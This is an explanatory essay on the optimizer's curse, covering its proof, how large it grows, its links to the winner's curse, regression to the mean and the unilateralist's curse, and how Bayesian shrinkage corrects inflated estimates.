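# The Optimizer's Curse and Overconfident Action by Well-Meaning Agents

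## What the optimizer's curse is and why it happens

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which an agent estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate, and on average gets less value than estimated. This happens even when the agent makes every estimate honestly and has no tendency to err upward. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and traced it to selection rather than to any fault in the individual estimates. It arises wherever people rank options by uncertain estimates, including in capital budgeting, hiring, oil exploration, and the choice between machine-learning models.

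### An honest analyst

Suppose a company asks an analyst which of several projects to fund. She has three months and a modest budget to study them. She estimates each project's value and recommends the one with the highest estimate. She has no favourite and gains nothing from the choice.

The *true value* of a project, written μ, is how good the project is by the standard the analyst ought to serve, which here is the company's profit. Smith and Winkler think of it as the figure she would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. In practice she has only an *estimate*, written V. They suggest that a $50,000 study might produce her estimates, while calculating the true values would cost millions. The random error in an estimate is *noise*, measured by its standard deviation σ. The project's eventual payoff will also differ from its true value, since a sound drilling project can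 still hit a dry well. That kind of luck averages out over many decisions, but the gap between estimate and true value may not.

Her estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that if she studied the same project many times, with fresh evidence each time, her errors would average zero. In symbols, E[Vᵢ | μ] = μᵢ for every project i, where μ is the list of all true values.

Even if each project's estimate is right on average, the recommended project's estimate tends to be too high. Unbiasedness holds for a project named in advance, but the analyst chooses the recommended project by comparing the estimates. A project is more likely to be recommended if its estimate errs upward than if it errs downward.

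### The proof

Call the chosen project k and the truly best project m. They may or may not be the same project. The analyst chose k because its estimate was highest, so Vₖ ≥ Vₘ. Project m is truly the best, so μₖ ≤ μₘ. Taking the true values away from the estimates gives

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ.

Now average both sides over the noise. The true values alone determine which project is m, before the analyst makes any estimate, so unbiasedness applies to it and the right-hand side averages zero. Therefore

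E[Vₖ − μₖ] ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the *expected disappointment*, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) and the essay *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) both prove the theorem along these lines. The argument holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve, the estimates aren't independent, and some are far noisier than others.

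According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, if a single option is truly best, the expected disappointment is strictly above zero whenever there is any chance of a wrong choice. When options tie, it can be positive even without that chance. If three projects are equally good, for example, the analyst cannot choose wrongly, but her highest estimate will usually exceed the estimate of any one project named beforehand. In general, the expected disappointment is positive whenever another option's estimate has some chance of exceeding that of a truly best option.

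The same two inequalities also show what the disappointment consists of. Since Vₘ − μₘ averages zero,

E[Vₖ − μₖ] = E[Vₖ − Vₘ] + E[μₘ − μₖ].

The term E[Vₖ − Vₘ] is the margin by which the top estimate exceeds the best option's own estimate. This is a forecasting error, which by itself loses the company nothing. The term E[μₘ − μₖ] is the value the company loses because the analyst did not pick the best project. Two agents can therefore have the same expected disappointment even if one loses a lot of value and the other loses none.

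One can check the diagnosis by giving the analyst a second set of estimates, also unbiased and with errors independent of those in the original set. She chooses by the original set, as before, but forecasts the value of her choice from the new one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* includes the short calculation: the expected disappointment is now exactly zero. The new estimate played no part in putting the project on top, so its errors have no reason to lean upward. The trouble lies in using one number both to choose and to forecast. (She may still have chosen the wrong project. The new estimates correct her forecast and leave her choice as it was.)

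### How large the effect is

Smith and Winkler's standard illustration, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimate. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so the chosen option looks better than it is seven times in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and since the option is worth zero, that is the expected disappointment.

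The overestimate grows in proportion to the noise. If three projects are each truly worth $10 million and the analyst's estimates have noise of $2 million, the estimate for the project she recommends will average about $11.7 million.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. The chance that all n independent estimates fall below a level v is the chance that a single estimate does, raised to the power n, and this gives the average of the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler published the results for up to 10 options. For 30, Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives a disappointment of about twice the noise. The forum essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes that passage. The values for 100 and 1,000 come from the same calculation.

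| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The growth is slow because the tail of a bell curve thins so quickly. About one estimate in 44 lands more than two standard deviations too high, one in 740 lands more than three too high, and one in roughly 31,600 more than four. A hundredfold increase in the number of options, from 10 to 1,000, only about doubles the disappointment. Doubling the noise does the same without adding a single option. (Errors with fatter tails than the bell curve's produce faster growth.)

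This calculation understates the harm of long lists for an analyst with a fixed budget, because it assumes that her estimates stay equally noisy as the list grows. If she spreads the same effort over a hundred times as many projects, and noise falls with the square root of effort as it does in ordinary sampling, each estimate becomes ten times noisier. Her expected disappointment rises about twentyfold.

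### When the options really differ

Smith and Winkler note that equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. They therefore also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with noise of 1. As the separation Δ grows, the agent picks the best option more often and the disappointment shrinks.

The numbers Smith and Winkler first published for this case were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to the problem, and in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) they traced it to an error in their simulation model and published new figures. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes from twelve years later, which reproduce the original page.

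| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

On the corrected figures, the disappointment halves only when the separation between the options reaches about 1.3 times the noise, whereas on the 2006 figures a modest difference nearly eliminates the curse. When the separation equals the noise, the agent chooses the best option 73% of the time but still overrates its choice by 0.54 on average.

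The agent chooses wrongly 27% of the time, and each wrong choice loses at least one unit of true value. So at least 0.27 of the 0.54 disappointment is value the agent could have had by choosing the best option. When the true values were equal, this loss was zero, although the disappointment was larger.

The effect is weaker when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing the same oil field, all of which rest on one estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the error doesn't lead the analyst to favour any one plan. In their simplest case, two options are equally good, and the agent overrates or underrates each by the same fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high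 by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one option always looks too good, and the agent picks it.

Shared errors can still lead to a bad decision. An agent who overestimates the oil in a field will overvalue every plan for extracting it, and may go ahead with one when the right decision was to leave the field alone. This can happen because the error raises the estimated value of every extraction plan without changing the estimated value of leaving the field alone.

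### Where the idea comes from

Keith Brown described the effect before it was called the optimizer's curse, in a two-page note in the *Journal of Finance* in 1974 on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, summarises Brown's point that if a firm considers many projects and selects only a few, the selected projects will tend to earn less than the firm projected, even if its projections are unbiased for the complete set. A firm that audits only the projects it adopted will see a record of over-optimistic forecasts, and may wrongly blame its forecasters.

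J. Richard Harrison and James March extended the idea beyond finance in 1984, in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. They called the difference between what a decision maker expects and gets the "postdecision surprise", and they showed that decision makers should expect unpleasant surprises when uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. Thaler applies their result to a university department that is hiring. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it will hire, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

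In 2006, Smith and Winkler added the general theorem, the name, and a remedy that uses Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before the agent chooses. They argued that decision analysts, whose work is largely ranking options by estimated value, did not understand or appreciate the effect well. They also thought it might help explain why executives distrust the analyses they receive. On this view, an executive who discounts the estimated value of a recommended project is being sensible, even if she cannot explain why.

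The statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleagues Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently reached a version of the same result in a 2007 paper on decision trees, in which an agent makes a choice at each of many branches. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls that the paper received three citations in nearly twenty years, and partly blames its "dry-as-dust title".

### The winner's curse

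The optimizer's curse is related to the better-known winner's curse in auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971 to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. In Thaler's explanation, several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on an unbiased estimate from its own experts. Companies with high estimates tend to bid high, so the winner is likely to be the company whose experts overestimated the most. It may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a profit but find the tract less valuable than its experts estimated. Thaler counts both outcomes as forms of the winner's curse.

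The milder form has much the same mathematics as the optimizer's curse, but in the auction many agents estimate the value of one object, and the highest bidder's estimate is the one that counts. The analyst estimates the values of many objects and chooses among them herself. She has no rivals, so she doesn't face the bidder's strategic problem. With more rivals, a bidder must bid higher to win, but winning is also stronger evidence of an overestimate, which is a reason to bid lower. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company that had won a tract against 50 others should feel ill.

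Experiments suggest that people handle this badly. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Because the highest bid won each auction, the winners overpaid on average even though the students as a group undervalued the jars.

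John Kagel and Dan Levin varied the number of bidders in laboratory auctions. Groups of three to five usually made a profit, about 65% of what theory predicts for rational bidders. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, while theory predicts a profit of $4.68. They lost money because they bid more aggressively against more rivals, when they should have bid more cautiously. In a related experiment with Douglas Dyer, construction managers who bid for contracts at work did no better than students. The experimenters concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade that they could not apply in the laboratory.

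The evidence from real oil leases is harder to interpret. Walter Mead and his colleagues examined 1,223 leases that the US government issued in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969, and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. Kenneth Hendricks and his colleagues reanalysed the same sales under different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices, and found that the companies had made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 firms and consortia that bid most often would have earned more if they had scaled all their bids down. That is evidence for the winner's curse, though weaker than Mead's figures alone would be.

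### Regression to the mean

The optimizer's curse is closely related to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high measurements to overstate the truth and of unusually low ones to understate it. Another objection is that the curse is nothing more than this. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows how regression leads to the curse. A manager who receives noisy appraisals will overrate the proposals that look unusually good and underrate those that look unusually bad. But the manager rejects the bad-looking proposals and never learns what they were worth, so only the overestimates come to light.

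Regression to the mean, however, happens even without a choice between options. In one of Rasmusen's examples, new policies are worth 90 on average, with a spread of 15, and appraisals have noise of 15 too. A policy appraised at 110 is then worth about 100 on average, even if it is the only policy anyone appraised.

In a particular case, regression to the mean can even suggest that the top appraisal is too low. Suppose three policies from the same population receive appraisals of 70, 75 and 80. All three fall below the population average of 90, so each is probably better than it looks, including the top one. This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, which is that the top appraisal is too high on average across all the sets of appraisals a manager might receive. The proof of the curse also holds for any fixed list of true values, whereas regression to the mean makes sense only if the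 values come from a population.

The comparison shows how estimates can be unbiased and still mislead. If estimates are unbiased, then the estimates for options that are really worth 100 average 100. But a decision maker starts with an estimate, say 110, and needs to know what options with that estimate are worth on average. Her estimates are *calibrated* if those options are worth 110 on average and the same holds at every other level. Rasmusen's appraisals are unbiased but not calibrated, and an agent who treats an unbiased estimate as calibrated will expect too much of whatever looks best.

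### Disappointment or something worse

Gelman holds that the optimizer's curse creates wrong expectations but doesn't lead to bad decisions. In his account, the error comes afterwards, when someone adds up the expected payoffs of those decisions and takes the total at face value. He is right in many cases. If every estimate is equally noisy and the agent knows nothing else that separates the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, however much the agent overrates it.

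A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a case with a different outcome. Ten boxes of gold coins are labeled with estimates of how many coins they hold. One label reads 50 and is accurate. The other nine are very noisy, and the highest of them reads 60, but each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins. An agent who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of a certain 50. The agent's aim of getting the most gold was sound, but it chose a worse box because an unreliable label overstated what was inside.

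In the coin example, the loss is five coins. A company, a government or an artificial agent can face the same choice between an option it understands well and one that looks better partly because nobody has measured it properly, but with far more at stake. Does the error still only cause disappointment, or can it lead a well-meaning agent, one that aims at the true value it ought to serve, to act recklessly?

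## How an inflated estimate leads to an imprudent action

Suppose an agent picks an option that it estimates is worth 12 but is really worth 10. If its evidence gave it no reason to prefer anything else, it chose well and is merely disappointed. If a more careful reading of the same evidence would have pointed to an alternative worth 11, it could have chosen better, although it still gained something. If the option was instead worth −2 and doing nothing was worth 0, the agent did harm by the standard it was trying to serve.

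The standard in each case is the best decision the agent could have made with the evidence it had. Anyone with noisy estimates will sometimes pass over the option that is actually best, and that alone doesn't show that they decided badly.

### When the highest estimate is still the best pick

In a simple example, an agent chooses among ten options whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its estimates have normally distributed errors with the same mean and standard deviation, and it knows nothing else about the options. An option's true value is then half its estimate on average, so an option estimated at 2 is worth 1. Halving every estimate to correct for this would not change the ranking. The highest of the ten estimates averages 2.18, and the chosen option is worth 1.09 on average, half of what the agent expected. A random pick would average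 0, and no other way of using the ten estimates would average more than 1.09.

*Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a similar observation. If two quantities are positively correlated in a bell-curve pattern and an agent can see only one, picking the highest value of the visible quantity is the best way to get a high value of the hidden one.

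Participants in online forums have used this to object to the more alarming interpretations of the curse. They argue that it does not make people who optimize worse off than people who don't. One of them imagined a machine that can identify the better of two options but cannot estimate how good either is. It forms no expectations, so results cannot fall short of them. Yet if it ranks options as an ordinary optimizer does, it will buy the same stocks and give the same advice. On this view, only the choice and its true value matter, and the inflated estimate has no effect on the outcome.

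The objection is sound if the options are ranked correctly and the decision needs only a ranking. It agrees with Gelman's view that the optimizer's decisions are fine and only the forecast is wrong. But the ranking can be wrong when some estimates are noisier than others, or when one option is to do nothing. An agent that must decide how much to commit, or whether to check before acting, also needs the estimate itself to be accurate.

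### Options with unequal noise

In an example on Arbital, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are truly worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have noise of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates have noise of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but according to the entry, the agent is likely to pick one of the bad five.

The highest of the five good estimates averages about 12. A bad action looks better than that if its estimate is too high by more than 32, which is only a third of a standard deviation and happens 37% of the time. The chance that all five bad actions have estimates below 12 is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%. So the naive optimizer, which takes the action with the highest raw estimate, picks a bad action about 90% of the time. Its choice is worth −17 on average, compared with −5 for a random choice, but its estimate of that choice averages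 about 99.

The result depends on how many options the agent compares:

| Options of each kind | Chance of picking a bad one | Average true value of the pick | Average for a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | −1.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 61% | −8.4 | −5 |
| 5 | 90% | −17.1 | −5 |
| 10 | 99% | −19.7 | −5 |

The estimates help on balance when the agent has one option of each kind, but once it has two of each, it would do better to ignore the estimates. The quality of the options is the same in every row, so the extra loss comes entirely from considering more of them. Each additional bad option adds another chance of a very large overestimate, while an additional good option can raise the highest estimate among the good options only slightly.

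The noise in this example is fifty times greater for the bad options than for the good ones, but the naive optimizer can do worse than a random pick even when the gap is smaller. If the noisier five options were worth 5 each, with noise of 10, it would pick one of them 73% of the time and average 6.4, while a random pick would average 7.5. The agent would do no harm in this case, because every option is beneficial.

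The forum essay *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates the same effect with a stock trader who must decide when in the month to sell. A computer predicts her profit at randomly chosen moments, and she sells at the moment with the highest prediction. When the predictions are exact, every additional one raises her average profit. The simulation then adds unbiased noise to the predictions, with more noise for moments further in the future. Some of her choices still cluster around the truly best moment, but others land late in the month, where the predictions are least reliable. More predictions now lower her average profit, eventually to below what she would earn by selling at random.

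### When the agent can't tell which estimates are noisy

In these examples an agent could notice that some estimates are much less reliable than others. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that the problem can arise even when all the candidates look alike. They modelled people of varying skill whose results depend partly on luck, and found that in some conditions the best results do not come from the people with the highest average skill.

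In one of their two models, success breeds success, as when a lucky first job helps someone get a better second one. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post about this line of research, explains the result. Extremely skilled people are rare, and they succeed so often anyway that early luck can add little to their record. An early run of luck carries a few of the many moderately skilled people to the top. The other model uses plain random noise and produces a similar pattern with enough noise. Denrell sums up the first model by saying that extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics rather than exceptional skill.

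A small calculation shows how hidden unreliability has this effect. Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the agent's estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine options in ten and 10 for the rest, and the agent cannot tell which are which.

| Estimate | Average true value of options with that estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 |
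| 2 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.07 |

Up to about 3, a higher estimate suggests a better option. Beyond that, it is mainly a sign of a bad measurement, since a well-measured option would almost never score 5. A naive optimizer chooses an option estimated at 5 over one estimated at 3, even though it should choose the 3. As far as the agent knows, every option has the same chance of a bad measurement, so equal noise is not enough to make the highest estimate the best pick. The errors must also lack the fat tails that a mixture of good and bad measurements creates.

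Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) extended the idea to repeated selection. In their model, the survivors' average skill rises over the early rounds. It later falls if luck carries over between rounds and has a long-tailed distribution, because only people with extreme luck last that long.

Some evidence from outside the models suggests a similar pattern. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their earnings around the age of forty. Oikofuge reports that average cognitive ability rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. That fits Denrell and Liu's account, but it would also fit a labour market in which the highest-paid jobs reward family connections, motivation or social skill. The study didn't measure the last two. The data give some reason to doubt that the highest earners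 are the cleverest people, but they don't establish that an employer would do better to hire someone who earns less.

### When doing nothing is better

Now suppose every option the agent has is harmful. Each is truly worth −1, each estimate has noise of 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent acts if its highest estimate is above 0.

A single estimate falls below zero with probability 0.84. If the errors are independent, all n estimates fall below zero with probability 0.84 to the power n. If at least one estimate does not fall below zero, the agent acts and loses 1.

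| Number of estimates | Chance that at least one is above zero | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −0.16 |
| 4 | 50% | −0.50 |
| 10 | 82% | −0.82 |
| 30 | 99% | −0.99 |

The agent almost always acts when it has thirty options. Its highest estimate averages about +1, so it expects a gain about as large as the loss it causes.

Which of the thirty actions the naive optimizer picks makes no difference, since all are equally bad. Its mistake is to compare the highest of thirty noisy estimates with an alternative whose value it knows. Doing nothing is in effect one more option on the list, but its estimate has no noise and so cannot be inflated by a lucky error. The machine that only ranks options would therefore do the same harm if it ranked the thirty actions and inaction in the same order as the naive optimizer, even though it would never expect a gain.

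Shared errors make the harm less frequent but do not eliminate it. If one mistaken assumption causes all the error in all thirty estimates, they rise and fall together, and the agent acts 16% of the time no matter how long its list is.

The example makes the strong assumption that every option is harmful. When most options are beneficial, an agent that holds back loses real value. The example most closely resembles situations in which a system already works and most interventions would make it worse.

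### One harmful option and many well-meaning agents

The arithmetic is the same if the estimates belong to different people. Ten options judged by one agent and one option judged by ten agents both produce ten estimates, any one of which can lead to action. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed the case with many agents. Each of N agents can undertake an initiative alone, whatever the rest think. Each wants to do so only if it would serve the common good, and each relies on an independent estimate with no bias in either direction. If the true value is V\* and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead is

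P = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ.

With a true value of −1 and noise of 1, the chance that at least one of four agents estimates a positive value is about 50%, as in the table above. The initiative goes ahead on the judgment of the most optimistic agent, so the group acts too often even if nobody in it is selfish, biased or unusually careless. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" includes a hypothetical example in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. The paper also includes the historical example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits,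 but the paper has no record of how many considered it and declined, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a test of it.

The curse can also make a group act too rarely if any one member can block an initiative, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues mention the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interest rather than a different estimate of the common good.

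A group of agents also faces a problem that a lone agent doesn't. Suppose initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, their true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in estimates also has a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent is right to act on any estimate above 0, even though the estimate exaggerates the benefit. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. An agent's decision to act matters only if all the others have declined, which is evidence that the initiative is worse than it looks. The same reasoning applies to a bidder in an auction, who should bid below her estimate.

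This adjustment requires each agent to know roughly how many others there are and how noisy their estimates are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this, and they discuss simpler remedies. The agents can share their evidence, although that is dangerous if the dispute is over whether to publish it. They can hold a majority vote, which makes the middle estimate decisive instead of the highest. They can even let the tallest member decide. Height is unrelated to judgment, but this rule makes the decision depend on one estimate instead of the highest of five, and in the paper's five-agent model it does nearly as well as the calculated threshold. Collective restraint has a precedent in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until the Asilomar conference of February 1975.

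One objection is that many advances came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, when most of those with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failed defiance. They add that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the practical advice, because how much an agent should hold back depends on what else is already holding people back, which the model does not account for.

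### Committing too much

An agent can also choose the right option, one that really is beneficial, and still do harm by doing too much of it. Let s be the scale of the action, such as the number of hectares a farmer plants with a new crop. Each unit brings a true benefit of μ, but costs rise faster than scale, and the total cost is s²/2. The payoff is then

μs − s²/2.

The best scale is s = μ, which yields μ²/2. An agent that takes its estimate V at face value sets s = V and gets

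μV − V²/2 = μ²/2 − (V − μ)²/2.

The loss is half the square of the error, so small errors hardly matter. An agent that overestimates μ by 10% gives up 1% of the possible gain, and one that overestimates it by half gives up a quarter. An estimate of twice the true value eliminates the gain, and any higher estimate makes a beneficial act harmful. If μ is 10, the best scale yields 50, a scale of 20 yields nothing, and a scale of 25 loses 62.5. An underestimate reduces the gain as much as an overestimate of the same size, but it cannot cause harm here, because at worst the agent plants nothing.

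Selecting the option with the highest estimate makes large overestimates common. Suppose several options all have a true μ of 10 and the estimates have noise of 5. The highest estimate will probably be above 10, so an agent that chooses that option and scales its commitment to the estimate will probably commit too much.

| Number of equally good options | Average scale (best scale: 10) | Average payoff (best possible: 50) |
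|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 38 |
| 10 | 18 | 16 |
| 30 | 20 | −5 |
| 100 | 23 | −31 |

Although the agent cannot choose the wrong option here, and no option is harmful at a sensible scale, an agent with thirty options is not only disappointed but does worse on average than one that never acts. This result depends on the cost curve. The problem would not arise if the scale were fixed in advance, as with a bridge that the agent either builds or doesn't.

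### Skipping the check

An agent that overestimates an option can often discover the error before it is too late, but whether it checks depends on how certain it is. A check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision, and an agent that treats its estimate as exact believes that no result could.

In the earlier example, one box is known to hold 50 gold coins and the other is labelled 60 but holds 45. Suppose the agent may look inside the second box before choosing, for a fee of one coin. If it takes the label as exact, it expects to learn nothing by looking, so it saves the fee, takes the second box and ends up with 45. Now suppose the agent thinks the second box is equally likely to hold 45 or 75. Its average estimate is still 60, so it overestimates the box by just as much. But looking now has an even chance of saving it five coins, so it should be willing to pay up to 2.5.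 It pays one, finds 45, takes the first box and ends up with 49.

Checks are most useful where selection causes the most harm. In the earlier example with ten harmful options, the agent acted 82% of the time and lost 0.82 on average. Suppose that whenever it was about to act, it gave up 0.1 to run a perfect check on its chosen option, and dropped the option if the check showed it was harmful. Its average loss would fall to 0.08. A second estimate of the chosen option would also help, even with the same noise of 1. If the agent acted only when that estimate was also above zero, it would act 13% of the time. The second estimate must not share the first one's errors, however. An agent that reruns the same analysis on the same data will repeat its error and may take the agreement as confirmation.

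### Overestimation and excessive certainty

The word *overconfidence* covers both faults in the coin example, *overestimation* (expecting more than one will get) and *excessive certainty* (believing one's estimate is more precise than it is). Either can occur without the other. An investor may expect far too much of a share while admitting that she could be badly wrong, or she may be far too sure of a forecast that is too low. Psychologists also call people overconfident when they rank themselves too highly against others. That kind matters for the unilateralist's curse, since an agent who thinks her judgment is better than everyone else's will see no reason to defer to them.

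The optimizer's curse leads agents to overestimate the option they choose, but it does not make them more certain. An analyst can report the noise in each of her estimates correctly and still, on average, overrate the project she recommends.

Her reports will nevertheless look too certain. Suppose she gives each of several equally good projects a range that extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of her estimate. For any project named in advance, the range contains the true value 95% of the time. For the project with the highest estimate, the range contains it 78% of the time if there are ten projects and 47% if there are thirty. This happens because choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high, not because the ranges are too narrow.

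An auditor can tell the two faults apart by how the forecasts fail. If the analyst is too certain, true values will fall outside her ranges on both sides, for rejected projects as well as chosen ones. If selection is the only problem, the chosen projects will nearly always miss on the low side, but her ranges for the full set will be accurate. An auditor who sees only the chosen projects can judge only by the direction of the misses, and a general bias toward optimism would also make them low.

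The curse therefore cannot by itself explain why an agent fails to check. The agent must also overestimate how reliable its estimates are, and selection doesn't cause that. This overconfidence also does harm in the other cases, because an agent that ignores noise has no reason to prefer a well-measured option to a badly measured one, to demand a margin before it acts, or to start on a small scale. The naive optimizer may know that its estimates are noisy, but it doesn't use that knowledge when it chooses.

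## Bayesian shrinkage and why it removes the curse

An agent can remove the optimizer's curse by correcting its estimates before comparing them, without collecting new evidence. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, which they described as "disciplined skepticism", replaces each unbiased estimate with a calibrated one.

Unbiasedness concerns the average estimate for a given true value, while calibration concerns the average true value for a given estimate. The statistician Stephen Senn (2008) calls these averages the forward and backward expectations. He compares inferring one from the other to concluding that all Europeans are Greeks because all Greeks are Europeans. To get from the forward expectation to the backward one, an agent needs a prior, which describes how common options of each true value are.

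### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the agent's prior for an option's true value μ is a bell curve with mean m and variance τ². Its estimate V has normally distributed noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given V is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the result is another bell curve, with its mean at its peak. At the peak the slope is zero, which gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the corrected value

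C = (σ²m + τ²V)/(σ² + τ²).

An equivalent form of the formula is C = m + α(V − m), where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The correction moves the estimate toward the prior mean and keeps a fraction α of the original distance. If the estimate is precise, α is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. If the noise is much larger than the spread of true values, α is close to 0 and the corrected estimate is close to the prior mean. In Rasmusen's example, the noise equals the spread, so α is one half and the correction lowers an appraisal of 110 to 100, halfway to the average of 90.

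The corrected values are no longer unbiased. Policies that are truly worth 110 receive appraisals of 110 on average, and the correction lowers that average to 100. A noisy estimate cannot be both unbiased and calibrated, and the agent needs calibration to choose well.

### A worked example

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a charity evaluator who compares 30 interventions by how many lives they save per million dollars. The true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. Therefore

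α = 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8,

and an intervention that the evaluator estimates at 250 lives has a corrected value of 200.

Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically too high by about 50 lives, or 25%. The formula predicts this proportion, because an intervention worth 0.8 times its estimate on average has an estimate 1.25 times its worth. When the evaluator multiplied every estimate by 0.8, it was as likely to underestimate the top intervention as to overestimate it.

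More generally, if all options share the same prior and the same noise, the naive optimizer's expected disappointment is

c × σ²/√(σ² + τ²),

where c is the multiple for that number of options when all are equally good, such as 2.04 for 30. In titotal's example this comes to 46 lives. If τ is zero, the options really are equally good, and the disappointment is c × σ, as before. As τ grows, it falls toward zero.

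This resolves a puzzle that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises. If the prior is very wide, α is close to 1 and the corrected values are almost the same as the raw ones, yet only the corrected values are supposed to be free of the curse. If true values really are that spread out, noise rarely determines which option ranks first, so the curse barely affects the raw estimates either. If the true values are closer together than the agent believes, its prior is wrong and it will still be disappointed.

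### Why choosing adds no error

The proof that the correction works does not need bell curves. Let V now stand for the whole list of estimates, and let Cᵢ = E[μᵢ | V] be the average true value of option i given that list. The agent chooses the option k with the highest corrected value. The list determines which option that is, so

E[Cₖ − μₖ | V] = Cₖ − E[μₖ | V] = 0.

This is true for every list the agent might see, and therefore on average over all of them, so the expected disappointment is exactly zero.

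The proof assumes that the agent has the right prior and noise model, but it does not require equal noise or independent errors. It also holds if the agent chooses the third-highest option or the first in alphabetical order. The corrected value already accounts for all the estimates, including which is highest, so the choice gives the agent no further information about the error.

Choosing option k also gives the best average result that any rule can get from the same estimates. If another rule picks option j, the average true value of that pick is Cⱼ, which cannot exceed Cₖ because k has the highest corrected value. The naive rule does worse on average unless it always picks an option whose corrected value equals Cₖ.

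The correction also helps an agent that must decide how much to commit. In the earlier farming example, the payoff from planting s hectares was μs − s²/2. Given the estimates, the average payoff is Cs − s²/2, where C is the corrected value. This is highest when the farmer plants C hectares, which yields C²/2 on average. If C is negative, the farmer should plant nothing. The naive optimizer with thirty options lost more than it gained, but an agent that uses the corrected value at least breaks even on average.

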